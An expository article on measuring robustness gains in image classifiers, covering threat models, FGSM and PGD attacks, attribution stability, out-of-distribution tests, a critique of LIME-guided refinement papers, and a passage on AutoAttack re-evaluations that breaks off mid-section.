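# Measuring Robustness Gains from Model Refinement: Adversarial Accuracy, Attribution Stability and Out-of-Distribution Tests

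## What it means to make a network more robust, and how that is measured

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and returns a score for every possible class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their weights from labelled examples. They are often very accurate on ordinary test pictures, but a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make a correct prediction wrong, and so can fog or an unfamiliar background. Robustness is the degree to which a network keeps working under such changes.

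A refinement is any change to a trained network, or to its training, that is meant to improve the network. Examples include retraining on altered pictures and adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Most of the evidence on whether refinements make networks more robust concerns image classifiers, and much of it comes from a few public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). It is unclear how much of this evidence applies to text or speech.

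### A gain is a difference

A robustness gain is a before-and-after difference on the same inputs under the same test:

gain = score of the refined network − score of the original network

If the inputs or the test change between the two measurements, the difference mixes the effect of the refinement with the effect of an easier test. The "before" figure is often missing. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took all 186 attack-resistant models in a public catalogue and looked up the clean accuracy of ordinary networks on the same tasks. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. The robust models scored 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on average than ordinary networks of matching design, depending on the dataset and the kind of attack they had to resist. About half of those matches were to a related design rather than the identical one. With exact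 matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the catalogue classifies 93.6% of clean pictures correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%, a gap that the 93.6% figure doesn't show on its own.

### Threat models and budgets

Calling a network "robust" means little without specifying what it is robust against. A threat model does this by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends. The goal may be to cause any wrong prediction or to make the network predict one particular wrong class. The paper advises assuming that the attacker knows everything about the network and its defence, which researchers call the white-box setting. Cryptographers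 make the same assumption because a secret design rarely stays secret.

Capabilities usually come down to a limit on how far the attacker may move the input. Write δ for the list of changes to the n input numbers. Two ways of measuring its size dominate:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size that the threat model allows. The ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε, while the ℓ2 norm limits the overall change, which the attacker may concentrate on a few pixels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the catalogue that Bunzel later used, set the budgets that most papers now follow: 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet.

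Budgets such as 8/255 have a denominator of 255 because an 8-bit pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and most programs divide it by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, a budget of ε = 0.03 equals 7.65/255. This is slightly less than the usual 8/255 (about 0.0314), so a result at 0.03 comes from a slightly easier test.

Budgets in different norms do not convert into one another, so a network can improve under one norm without improving under another. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Moving each of them by the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ2 budget, however, allows a single number to move by 0.5, which is half its full range and far outside the ℓ∞ budget.

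A gain at one budget also doesn't guarantee a gain at a larger one. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on pictures of clothing to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. The network correctly classified 72.98% of test pictures under attacks with that budget, but only 8.35% when the budget doubled to 0.2.

All of this is a narrow idealisation, because real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within a norm bound. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but they defend the practice because a network that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones too, so the test can at least expose weakness.

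### Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound

Let Δ be the set of changes that the threat model allows, and let (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) be the test inputs with their correct labels. Then

adversarial accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

The bracket equals 1 when the network f predicts the correct class and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an input scores 1 only if the prediction stays correct for every allowed change.

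Nobody can check every allowed change. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice means that exact methods do not scale to networks of useful size. Researchers instead run an attack, a program that searches Δ for a change that causes an error. A successful search proves that the input can be broken, but a failed search does not prove that the input is robust, since a better one might have succeeded. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on the exact value. Certified methods prove that no allowed change breaks a given input, so they give lower bounds, though often very pessimistic ones.

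Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 clean pictures correctly, and a perturbation within the budget can make it misclassify 30 of those 90. Its true adversarial accuracy is 60%, but an attack that succeeds on only 20 of the 30 gives a measured accuracy of 70%.

True adversarial accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same inputs, because Δ includes making no change. A measured figure can be higher, since an attack might accidentally move a misclassified picture into the correct class. Evaluators can prevent this by counting as failures all pictures that the network misclassifies before the attack. Some papers instead attack only the pictures that the network classified correctly, and could report 60 out of 90, or 66.7%, for the network in the example above. Adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy suggests that the two were measured on different inputs or that there was a mistake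 in the evaluation.

A measured gain in adversarial accuracy is the difference between two upper bounds, so it doesn't bound the true gain. If a refinement leaves true adversarial accuracy at 40% but makes breakable inputs harder for the attack to find, measured accuracy could rise from 45% to 60% even though the true gain is zero. Gradient masking, where a network's gradients mislead the attack although breakable inputs remain, produces this effect.

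### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's weights. For each input number it gives the direction that makes the prediction worse, and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one step, as large as the ℓ∞ budget permits:

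x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

A linear classifier with three inputs shows how FGSM can flip a prediction. Let the weights be w = (2, −1, 3) and the offset b = −1.05, and let the classifier predict "positive" when the score w·x + b is above zero. The input x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.20) has the true label "positive", and the classifier gets it right with a score of 1.00 − 0.40 + 0.60 − 1.05 = 0.15. The loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of the loss gradient are the opposite of the signs of the weights, (−1, +1, −1). FGSM with ε = 0.03 moves each input by 0.03 in these directions, producing (0.47, 0.43, 0.17). The new score is 0.94 − 0.43 + 0.51 − 1.05 = −0.03, so the classifier no longer predicts "positive".

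The score fell by 0.18, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.03 × 6. No ℓ∞ attack with this budget could have lowered it further, so FGSM is the exact worst case for a linear classifier. The drop also grows with the number of inputs, because changes too small to see add up across them. Goodfellow and colleagues centred their explanation of why such attacks work on this effect. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures with the same average weight size would lose 0.03 × 2 × 3,072, or about 184, from its score. When their linear model had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

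Deep networks are not linear, and the direction that looks worst at x may stop being the worst a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient at each:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Take a step of size α, smaller than ε, to get xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)).
3. Project the result back into the allowed set. For ℓ∞ this means clipping each number to within ε of its original value, and then to the valid pixel range from 0 to 1.
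4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps. Careful evaluators also restart from several random points and count the input as broken if any run succeeds.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard tool, and its CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of attack matters. The same network scored 87.3% on clean images and, at a budget of 8/255, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The scores under attack fell only because the search for adversarial examples improved. Comparing an original network under 20-step PGD with a refined one under FGSM would therefore overstate the gain from refinement by about ten percentage points.

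The same paper gave adversarial training its usual form, as a problem with one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to an input that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep the average loss low even under those changes. In practice the two alternate. The training program runs PGD on each example in a batch against the current weights, computes the loss on the altered inputs, and adjusts the weights to lower it. It then repeats these steps on the next batch, running a new attack against the updated weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure when the functions are smooth and the inner problem is solved exactly. Neither condition holds for real networks, as Mądry and colleagues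 acknowledge, but the loss on attacked inputs still fell steadily in their experiments.

The quality of the inner attack matters a great deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a mixture of clean and FGSM-altered digits, and its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, which means its adversarial accuracy rose from 10.6% to 82.1%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learn to handle those examples but show no resistance to PGD. A gain measured only with the attack used in training is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on it even when that attack is strong.

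### Attributions

Accuracy on clean or attacked inputs does not show what a network bases its predictions on. An attribution scores each input feature by how much it contributed to a prediction. For images, people usually view these scores as a heatmap laid over the picture.

The plain input gradient is the oldest version for deep image networks. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned that in a linear model the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters, and that any smooth function looks linear close up. For a class c with score S꜀, the attribution of feature i is therefore

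Aᵢ = | ∂S꜀ / ∂xᵢ |

with the largest value across the colour channels standing for the whole pixel. For the three-input classifier above, it is (2, 1, 3).

Its weakness is saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only input there is gets no credit for an output that it entirely determines. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black picture, to the actual input:

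IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), but they depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites work in which a black baseline and an average-picture baseline gave opposite signs for most features of the same prediction.

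LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no gradients and treats the model as a black box. It divides a picture into patches of similar pixels called super-pixels, greys out random subsets of them, and records the model's output for each altered copy z. Then it fits a simple model g, usually a linear one with few non-zero weights, by minimising

Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )² + Ω(g), with πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

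Here z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which patches remain, D is the distance between a copy and the original, σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with that distance, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. The weights of g are the attribution, so LIME scores patches, whereas the other two methods score pixels. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same picture can give slightly different scores even when nothing else has changed.

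### Stability is not faithfulness

Attribution stability is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. A common formal version, max-sensitivity, takes the worst case within a radius r, much as adversarial accuracy does:

max-sensitivity = max over x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖

where φ(x) is the attribution at x. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, call insensitivity to minor changes a crucial property of any explanation method, with the proviso that the network's decision stays the same. If the decision flips, the explanation ought to change. Deep networks often fail the requirement for a geometric reason that Sarpong and Commey set out. A ReLU network is a patchwork of linear pieces that join without gaps, so crossing a seam barely moves the output. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the seam.

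Faithfulness is a different property: whether the attribution names the features that the model really uses. One measure, infidelity, compares the change in output that the attribution predicts for an alteration I with the change that actually occurs:

infidelity = E over I of ( I·φ(x) − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )²

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) illustrates the gap between stability and faithfulness with a constant explanation, which gives the same heatmap for every input and is therefore perfectly stable but worthless. In the three-input classifier, lowering the third input by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.3. The signed gradient (2, −1, 3) predicts this change exactly, while an attribution of all zeros predicts no change, for a squared error of 0.09. A stability test rates the two attributions equally because neither varies with the input. FGSM successfully attacked this same classifier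 with a budget of 0.03, so a stable and faithful explanation is not evidence of resistance to attack either.

An attribution can become more stable without becoming less faithful. Sarpong and Commey describe a result that averaging an attribution over nearby inputs lowers its max-sensitivity and, under stated conditions, does not worsen its infidelity. Faithfulness is hard to measure, however, because nobody has a true attribution to compare with. Researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the top-scoring features and measuring the change in output, but an image with features deleted is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the output may drop for that reason alone. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Stability is much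 easier to measure, which may be why papers report it so often, but a gain in stability alone could mean that the explanations have become less informative.

### Out-of-distribution tests, and why the measures disagree

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data and shares its incidental patterns. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as blurred or noisy copies, newly collected photographs, or pictures of familiar objects without their usual backgrounds. There is usually no attacker, and the score is an average over the new data, so evaluators can compute it directly, without the search for attacks that makes measured adversarial accuracy only a bound.

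An early example from Ribeiro and colleagues uses text instead of images. They trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Such a word is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, accuracy was only 57.3%. After the researchers removed many spurious features by hand and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to 88.6% on held-out posts but rose by 11.7 points, to 69.0%, on the web pages. The refinement would have looked harmful without this out-of-distribution (OOD) test.

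Adversarial accuracy, attribution stability and OOD accuracy can give conflicting results because each measures the response to a different kind of change. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier of wolves and huskies, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. An adversarially trained network that relied on snow in the same way might remain accurate under PGD, since a change of 8/255 per pixel cannot remove a snowfield. Its attributions might be stable and faithful because they always pointed to the snow, but it would still misclassify wolves photographed on grass.

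Recent evidence suggests that such disagreement also occurs outside contrived cases. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined explanation-guided learning, in which training uses information about which features should matter. Models chosen for their robustness to a shift in the shortcut did not necessarily give more plausible explanations, meaning ones that match what people consider relevant evidence. The training objectives that most improved plausibility were mostly different from those that most improved robustness. Improvements in faithfulness were weaker and showed no consistent order across datasets, network designs and explanation methods.

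## A classifier refined with LIME explanations: three claims and the figures behind them

If a classifier relies on features unrelated to the object in the picture, it should help to find them with an explanation method and train the network to ignore them. Ribeiro and colleagues did this by hand with their newsgroup classifier. Nayyem, Rakin and Wang (2024), in *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement*, automated the idea for images and claimed gains in adversarial accuracy, attribution stability and OOD generalisation. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, repeated the robustness claims and added a theoretical argument. Readers can check much of this using only the figures and formulas in the two papers.

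### The refinement loop

The procedure starts from a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, trained in the ordinary way. Each round then has four steps:

1. Run LIME on a set of pictures, which gives every feature j a weight βⱼ.
2. Flag feature j as spurious if its importance |βⱼ|, its gradient |∂f/∂xⱼ| or the variance of βⱼ across altered copies of the input exceeds a threshold. Collect the flagged features from the whole dataset in one set, F.
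3. Retrain the network, using the three remedies described below.
4. Run LIME on the retrained network, update F, and repeat until the robustness scores stop improving.

The first remedy is masking, which sets the flagged features to zero in the input. The other two are extra terms in the loss:

L = L_task + α · L_adv + λ · L_reg, with L_reg = (1/|F|) × Σ over j in F of (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

L_task is the usual classification loss. L_adv is the same loss on images altered by FGSM, so minimising it is adversarial training. L_reg penalises the network's sensitivity to the flagged features, and α and λ weight the two added terms.

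The flagging rule is odd because a high LIME weight is enough to flag a feature, and the features that a good classifier should use also have high weights. Nayyem and colleagues intend to flag only irrelevant features, such as background artefacts, but they give no rule for identifying them. Wang and colleagues count a feature as irrelevant if it matters to the network but not to a separately trained ResNet-50. That helps only if the ResNet-50 hasn't learned the same shortcut. If both networks had learned to recognise wolves by the snow, the comparison wouldn't flag the snow.

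Pooling the flags across the dataset is also a problem because F, read literally, is a list of pixel positions, and a position that shows sky in one photograph may show a dog's head in the next. Neither paper gives the thresholds, the values of α and λ, or the number of rounds, so it's hard to know how much of each picture the masking removed.

### The gain on CIFAR-10

Nayyem and colleagues trained both networks for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) and attacked them with FGSM and 40-step PGD.

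| CIFAR-10 test | Original | Refined | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | about 87% | about 85% | about −2 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 54.29% | 72.59% | +18.30 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% | +28.10 |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% | +27.35 |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 2.81% | 39.15% | +36.34 |

These figures pass the basic consistency checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend. PGD, an iterative attack, does more damage than the single-step attack in every pairing, larger budgets do more damage than smaller ones, and no attacked score exceeds the clean score. The table is therefore good evidence that the combined changes made this network considerably harder to attack with PGD, while lowering clean accuracy by about two points. Stronger attacks than PGD might shrink the gain, but they would have to be much stronger to remove all 36 points.

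CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, showed a smaller gain in robustness and a larger drop in clean accuracy. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01 rose from 27.61% to 41.41%, while clean accuracy fell from about 61% to 55%. That drop makes it hard to accept Wang and colleagues' claim that their framework improves robustness "without compromising clean accuracy".

### The missing control

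Only the refined network had adversarial training. This training raises accuracy under PGD with or without LIME explanations, so the 36-point gain cannot be credited to LIME.

The nearest substitute for the missing comparison is in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020). They trained a close variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, also for 30 epochs, using FGSM from a random starting point and no explanations. It scored 85.32% on clean images and 44.01% under PGD. The LIME-refined network scored about 85% and 39.15%, although it faced an easier test, with a budget of 0.03 instead of 8/255 and 40 steps instead of 50 with ten restarts. FGSM training alone can therefore produce a gain of this size. The LIME steps may still have contributed, because the two groups used different training schedules and may have differed in other ways that affect the scores.

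A proper control would hold those things fixed. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, show what that involves. They re-implemented more than twenty cheap forms of adversarial training in one codebase, with the same network design and training settings for all of them and no extra data, and trained each one three times. For the LIME procedure, the comparison would need at least four networks:

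- the original, with ordinary training
- one with FGSM training only
- one with FGSM training plus masking and gradient penalties on the features that LIME flagged
- one with FGSM training plus the same masking and penalties on an equal number of randomly chosen features

The third network's score minus the second's would be the gain from the added ingredient. The fourth network uses random masks to test whether masking helps by itself, since masking any part of a picture is a form of data augmentation. If random masks worked as well as LIME's, choosing pixels with LIME would add computation without improving the score.

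Adversarial accuracy can also vary between training runs. In the benchmark, FGSM training with a random start averaged 49.15% under 10-step PGD, with a standard deviation of 5.09 points across three runs. With that much variation, a five-point difference between two single runs would be very weak evidence of a real gain, and the CIFAR-10 figures for the LIME procedure are given without any spread across runs.

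Carlini and colleagues advise anyone who combines several defences to run an ablation study, which means removing the defences one at a time and measuring again. Wang and colleagues say in their conclusion that ablation studies confirm that refinement makes the model more stable and interpretable, but their paper contains no ablation results.

### Test pictures, repeated figures and attribution stability

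The 2024 procedure also does not fully separate training from testing. Nayyem and colleagues describe running LIME on the test inputs, building F from the results, and then retraining with F, so information from the test pictures enters the training of the network later evaluated on them. The effect is probably small next to a 36-point gain, because LIME doesn't need the correct labels and a single pooled list of features can carry only a little information about each picture. The flaw was still avoidable, since training pictures would have served just as well.

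The 2026 version of the algorithm does take its explanations from the training data, but all the CIFAR-10 attack figures Wang and colleagues quote match the 2024 figures to two decimal places. Retraining with different images for LIME and a new reference network would almost certainly have changed them. The later paper seems to describe a revised method but report the earlier results, or else the 2024 description was inaccurate.

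Other figures changed without explanation. On CIFAR-100 under PGD at ε = 0.01, the original network's reported accuracy fell from 27.61% in 2024 to 23.06% in 2026, while the refined network's rose from 41.41% to 41.96%. The gain from refinement therefore grew from 13.80 to 18.90 points, mostly because the original network's accuracy was lower.

Attribution stability is the easiest of the three claims to assess, because neither paper gives a number for it. Nayyem and colleagues list it among the improvements their analysis demonstrates, but they define only two measures, clean and adversarial accuracy. Wang and colleagues print LIME heatmaps that highlight the object for a robust model but not for a non-robust one. The robust model is an InceptionV3, a different network design, so the heatmaps do not compare the same model before and after refinement.

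The missing measurement would have taken little extra work, because the loop already computes the variance of each LIME weight to flag unstable features. Averaging that variance over held-out pictures, once for the original network and once for the refined one, would have given a first answer, and measures that compare feature rankings could have supplemented it. Running LIME several times on the same unaltered picture would show separately how much of the variance comes from LIME's own sampling noise.

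### Higher accuracy under attack than without one

To test OOD generalisation, both papers use CIFAR-10-C, which consists of CIFAR-10 test pictures with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts. Researchers normally use it to measure accuracy on the corrupted pictures without any attack. By that measure, Nayyem and colleagues found no gain: the original network peaked at around 75% for some corruptions, while the refined one settled at around 70%. They argue that the refined network is more consistent across corruption types, which may be true but doesn't make it more accurate.

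The gains are large only when the corrupted pictures are also attacked. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, the refined network scored 90.72% on pictures with altered brightness and 89.32% on those with speckle noise.

These scores can't describe the same network and the same pictures as the 70%. True adversarial accuracy cannot exceed accuracy without an attack. An attack sometimes corrects a mistake by chance, which raises the measured figure, but this happens far too rarely to explain the gap. To get from 70% to 90.72%, PGD would have had to correct more than two thirds of the network's mistakes without spoiling any correct predictions, even though it searches for changes that make predictions worse. The high score isn't specific to brightness either, since eleven of the twelve corruption types in the 2026 table have refined scores between 87% and 91% under the same attack.

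Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy because of an effect that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so a network trained on FGSM images can learn to recognise the resulting pattern and infer the label from it. The effect vanished when they used an iterative attack, presumably because its output is more varied and harder to recognise. PGD is also iterative, so label leaking is a poor explanation for the 90% accuracy under PGD.

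The 2024 paper's formula for adversarial accuracy averages over all test pictures. Perhaps the evaluators instead attacked only the pictures that the network had classified correctly. Then 90% would mean 90% of the 70%, or 63% of all pictures, which is possible. But this explanation doesn't fit the original network. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, that network scored 44.06% on uncorrupted pictures and 73.79% on pictures with altered brightness. Counting only the correctly classified pictures would raise the first figure to about 51%, still far below the second.

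The corruption test probably used different networks from the CIFAR-10 test. They may have been trained on corrupted pictures, since the 2024 paper graphs accuracy on each corruption type over 30 epochs of training. But the graphs would look much the same if the researchers had trained the networks on ordinary pictures and only tested them on corrupted ones after every epoch, and the paper doesn't make clear which they did. A network already trained on fog and speckle noise is no longer being tested on unfamiliar data, which is why Carlini and colleagues warn against training directly on corruption tests.

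The two papers also disagree about the corruption results. For speckle noise under PGD at ε = 0.01, the original network scores 41.52% in the 2024 text and 67.96% in the 2026 table, which reduces the gain from about 48 points to about 22. In the 2024 text, the refined network scores between 64% and 71% on all corruption types under PGD at ε = 0.03, but in the 2026 table it scores 56.66% for frost, 53.06% for Gaussian blur and 2.01% for fog. The table covers 12 of the 19 corruption types and has no column for accuracy without an attack, so readers can't use it to resolve the contradiction.

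### The fog row and catastrophic overfitting

The fog row of that table deserves a closer look:

| Refined network on foggy pictures | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.69% | 57.08% | 57.48% |
| PGD | 34.31% | 7.42% | 2.01% |

Tripling the budget made no difference to FGSM's success rate, while PGD went from fairly successful to almost completely successful. At ε = 0.03, nearly all the pictures could therefore be changed enough to make the network misclassify them, but FGSM was failing to find those changes. Anyone who had tested only with FGSM would have reported more than 57% accuracy on foggy pictures, compared with 6.84% for the original network.

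Kurakin and colleagues saw the same pattern in an ImageNet network they had trained on one-step attacks. As the budget rose from 2/255 to 16/255, the network's accuracy stayed between 73.5% and 74.5% under a one-step attack but fell from 29.1% to 1.5% under the iterative version.

A possible cause is catastrophic overfitting, Wong and colleagues' name for a sudden failure partway through FGSM training. The network loses almost all its resistance to PGD but keeps or even improves its resistance to FGSM. When they started FGSM from the original image instead of a random point, the trained network scored 85.18% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD.

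The failure is possible because the training loss measures only one altered version of each picture. A network can lower that loss either by becoming resistant to all the allowed changes or by changing its loss surface so that the gradient at the original picture no longer points towards a harmful change. In the second case, FGSM produces harmless changes, and the network is in effect training on clean pictures.

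Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured this bending with a quantity called gradient alignment:

alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓℓ(x), ∇ₓℓ(x + η) )

Here ℓ is the loss and η is a random change within the budget. The value is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the allowed region, and near 0 if gradients at neighbouring points are almost perpendicular. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. In a much smaller network with a single layer of four filters, they traced the problem to one filter that amplified fine-grained noise. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

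The collapse is hard to detect from training metrics. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network's weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches, while clean accuracy kept rising. To see why training didn't correct the problem, Pan interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, while accuracy under 10-step PGD fell by about 70% of its starting value. A weak iterative attack can also miss the collapse. Accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% while the 10-step version fooled the network on nearly every input.

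The fog row is consistent with catastrophic overfitting but doesn't prove it. Fog was also the hardest corruption for the original network, which scored only 4.98% under PGD at ε = 0.01, so foggy pictures may just be easy to attack. That would explain the low PGD scores, but not why FGSM did no more damage with a larger budget. The other eleven rows are stronger evidence against catastrophic overfitting, which usually affects a network's behaviour in general, because in those rows the refined network kept between 53% and 72% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03. The fog network alone could have collapsed if the researchers trained a separate network for each corruption type, but if they tested one network on everything, something particular to foggy pictures must be involved. Gradient alignment on foggy and ordinary pictures, or a record of PGD accuracy after each epoch, would help to decide between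 these possibilities.

The refined network shows no sign of collapse on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with 50.05% accuracy under FGSM and 39.15% under PGD at ε = 0.03. This is mildly encouraging for the method, because its FGSM formula starts from the unaltered image, the variant that failed completely for Wong and colleagues. The gradient penalty, the masking, the clean images in the loss or a small training budget may have prevented a collapse. Neither paper specifies the training budget. The four-network control would show whether the LIME steps make FGSM training more reliable, which might be their real benefit.

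### The claimed lower bound

Wang and colleagues also argue from theory that suppressing the flagged features must help. Let Δ_min(x) be the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction for x, whose correct class is y. They claim that

Δ_min(x) ≥ min over j ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − f_j(x) ) / L_eff(x), with L_eff(x) = ‖ ∇f_y(x) ⊙ (1 − m) ‖_q

The numerator is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. In the denominator, m is 1 for flagged features and 0 for the rest, so the multiplication ⊙ removes the flagged features from the gradient. The norm q depends on how the threat model measures changes. For ℓ∞ changes, it is the sum of the absolute values.

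The derivation starts from a linear approximation of each score, f_k(x + δ) ≈ f_k(x) + ∇f_k(x)·δ. A change δ then reduces the lead by at most ‖∇(f_y − f_j)(x)‖_q × ‖δ‖, so dividing the lead by the gradient norm gives the smallest change that could reduce it to zero. For a linear classifier, this result is exact. The three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 3) had a score of 0.15, and its absolute weights sum to 6, so the smallest ℓ∞ change that can flip it is 0.15/6 = 0.025.

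The argument fails at the next step, where the proof assumes that the gradients of flagged features are small and then sets them to zero. If the second input of the three-input classifier were flagged, the denominator would shrink from 6 to 5 and the bound would rise to 0.03. But moving every input by 0.027 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 0.162, which is enough to flip the prediction, so the supposed lower bound is higher than the true value. A weight of 1 is not small, but small gradients add up under this norm. A thousand flagged pixels with gradients of 0.01 contribute as much as ten pixels with gradients of 1.

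The final formula also omits the rival class's gradient. The derivation requires the gradient of f_y − f_j, but L_eff contains only the gradient of f_y. If the correct class's score were flat and a rival's score rose steeply, L_eff would be zero and the formula would imply infinite robustness.

Even with both errors corrected, the formula would still rely on a straight-line approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated saturation with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Suppose the classifier predicts "positive" when f is above 0.5. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the formula again gives an infinite distance, although lowering x by slightly more than 1.5 changes the prediction. A valid bound has to use the largest gradient norm anywhere in the region the attacker can reach. The gradient at x is a poor guide to that region after catastrophic overfitting, when gradients at neighbouring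 points are nearly perpendicular. Any training method that keeps gradients small throughout the region would do well on the corrected bound, with or without LIME.

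## Fifty published defences tested again with AutoAttack

Nayyem and colleagues tested their LIME-refined network with FGSM and 40-step PGD, using settings they chose themselves. Most papers on defences also chose their own attack settings, which made their robustness figures hard to compare and often too high. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to fix this. AutoAttack is a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 networks from 35 papers.

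Forty-nine of these networks always give the same prediction for the same picture. AutoAttack found a lower adversarial accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the published one, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation. The remaining networks add randomness to each prediction. AutoAttack's results were lower than all nine figures published for them, seven by more than 10 points.

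Of the 49 figures, 28 changed by less than five points. Some of the smallest changes may be unrelated to the strength of the attack, because a few papers had used only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some networks from released code.

### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed size, and the best size differs from network to network. Croce and Hein also found that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so the number of steps says little about how strong an attack is. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls:

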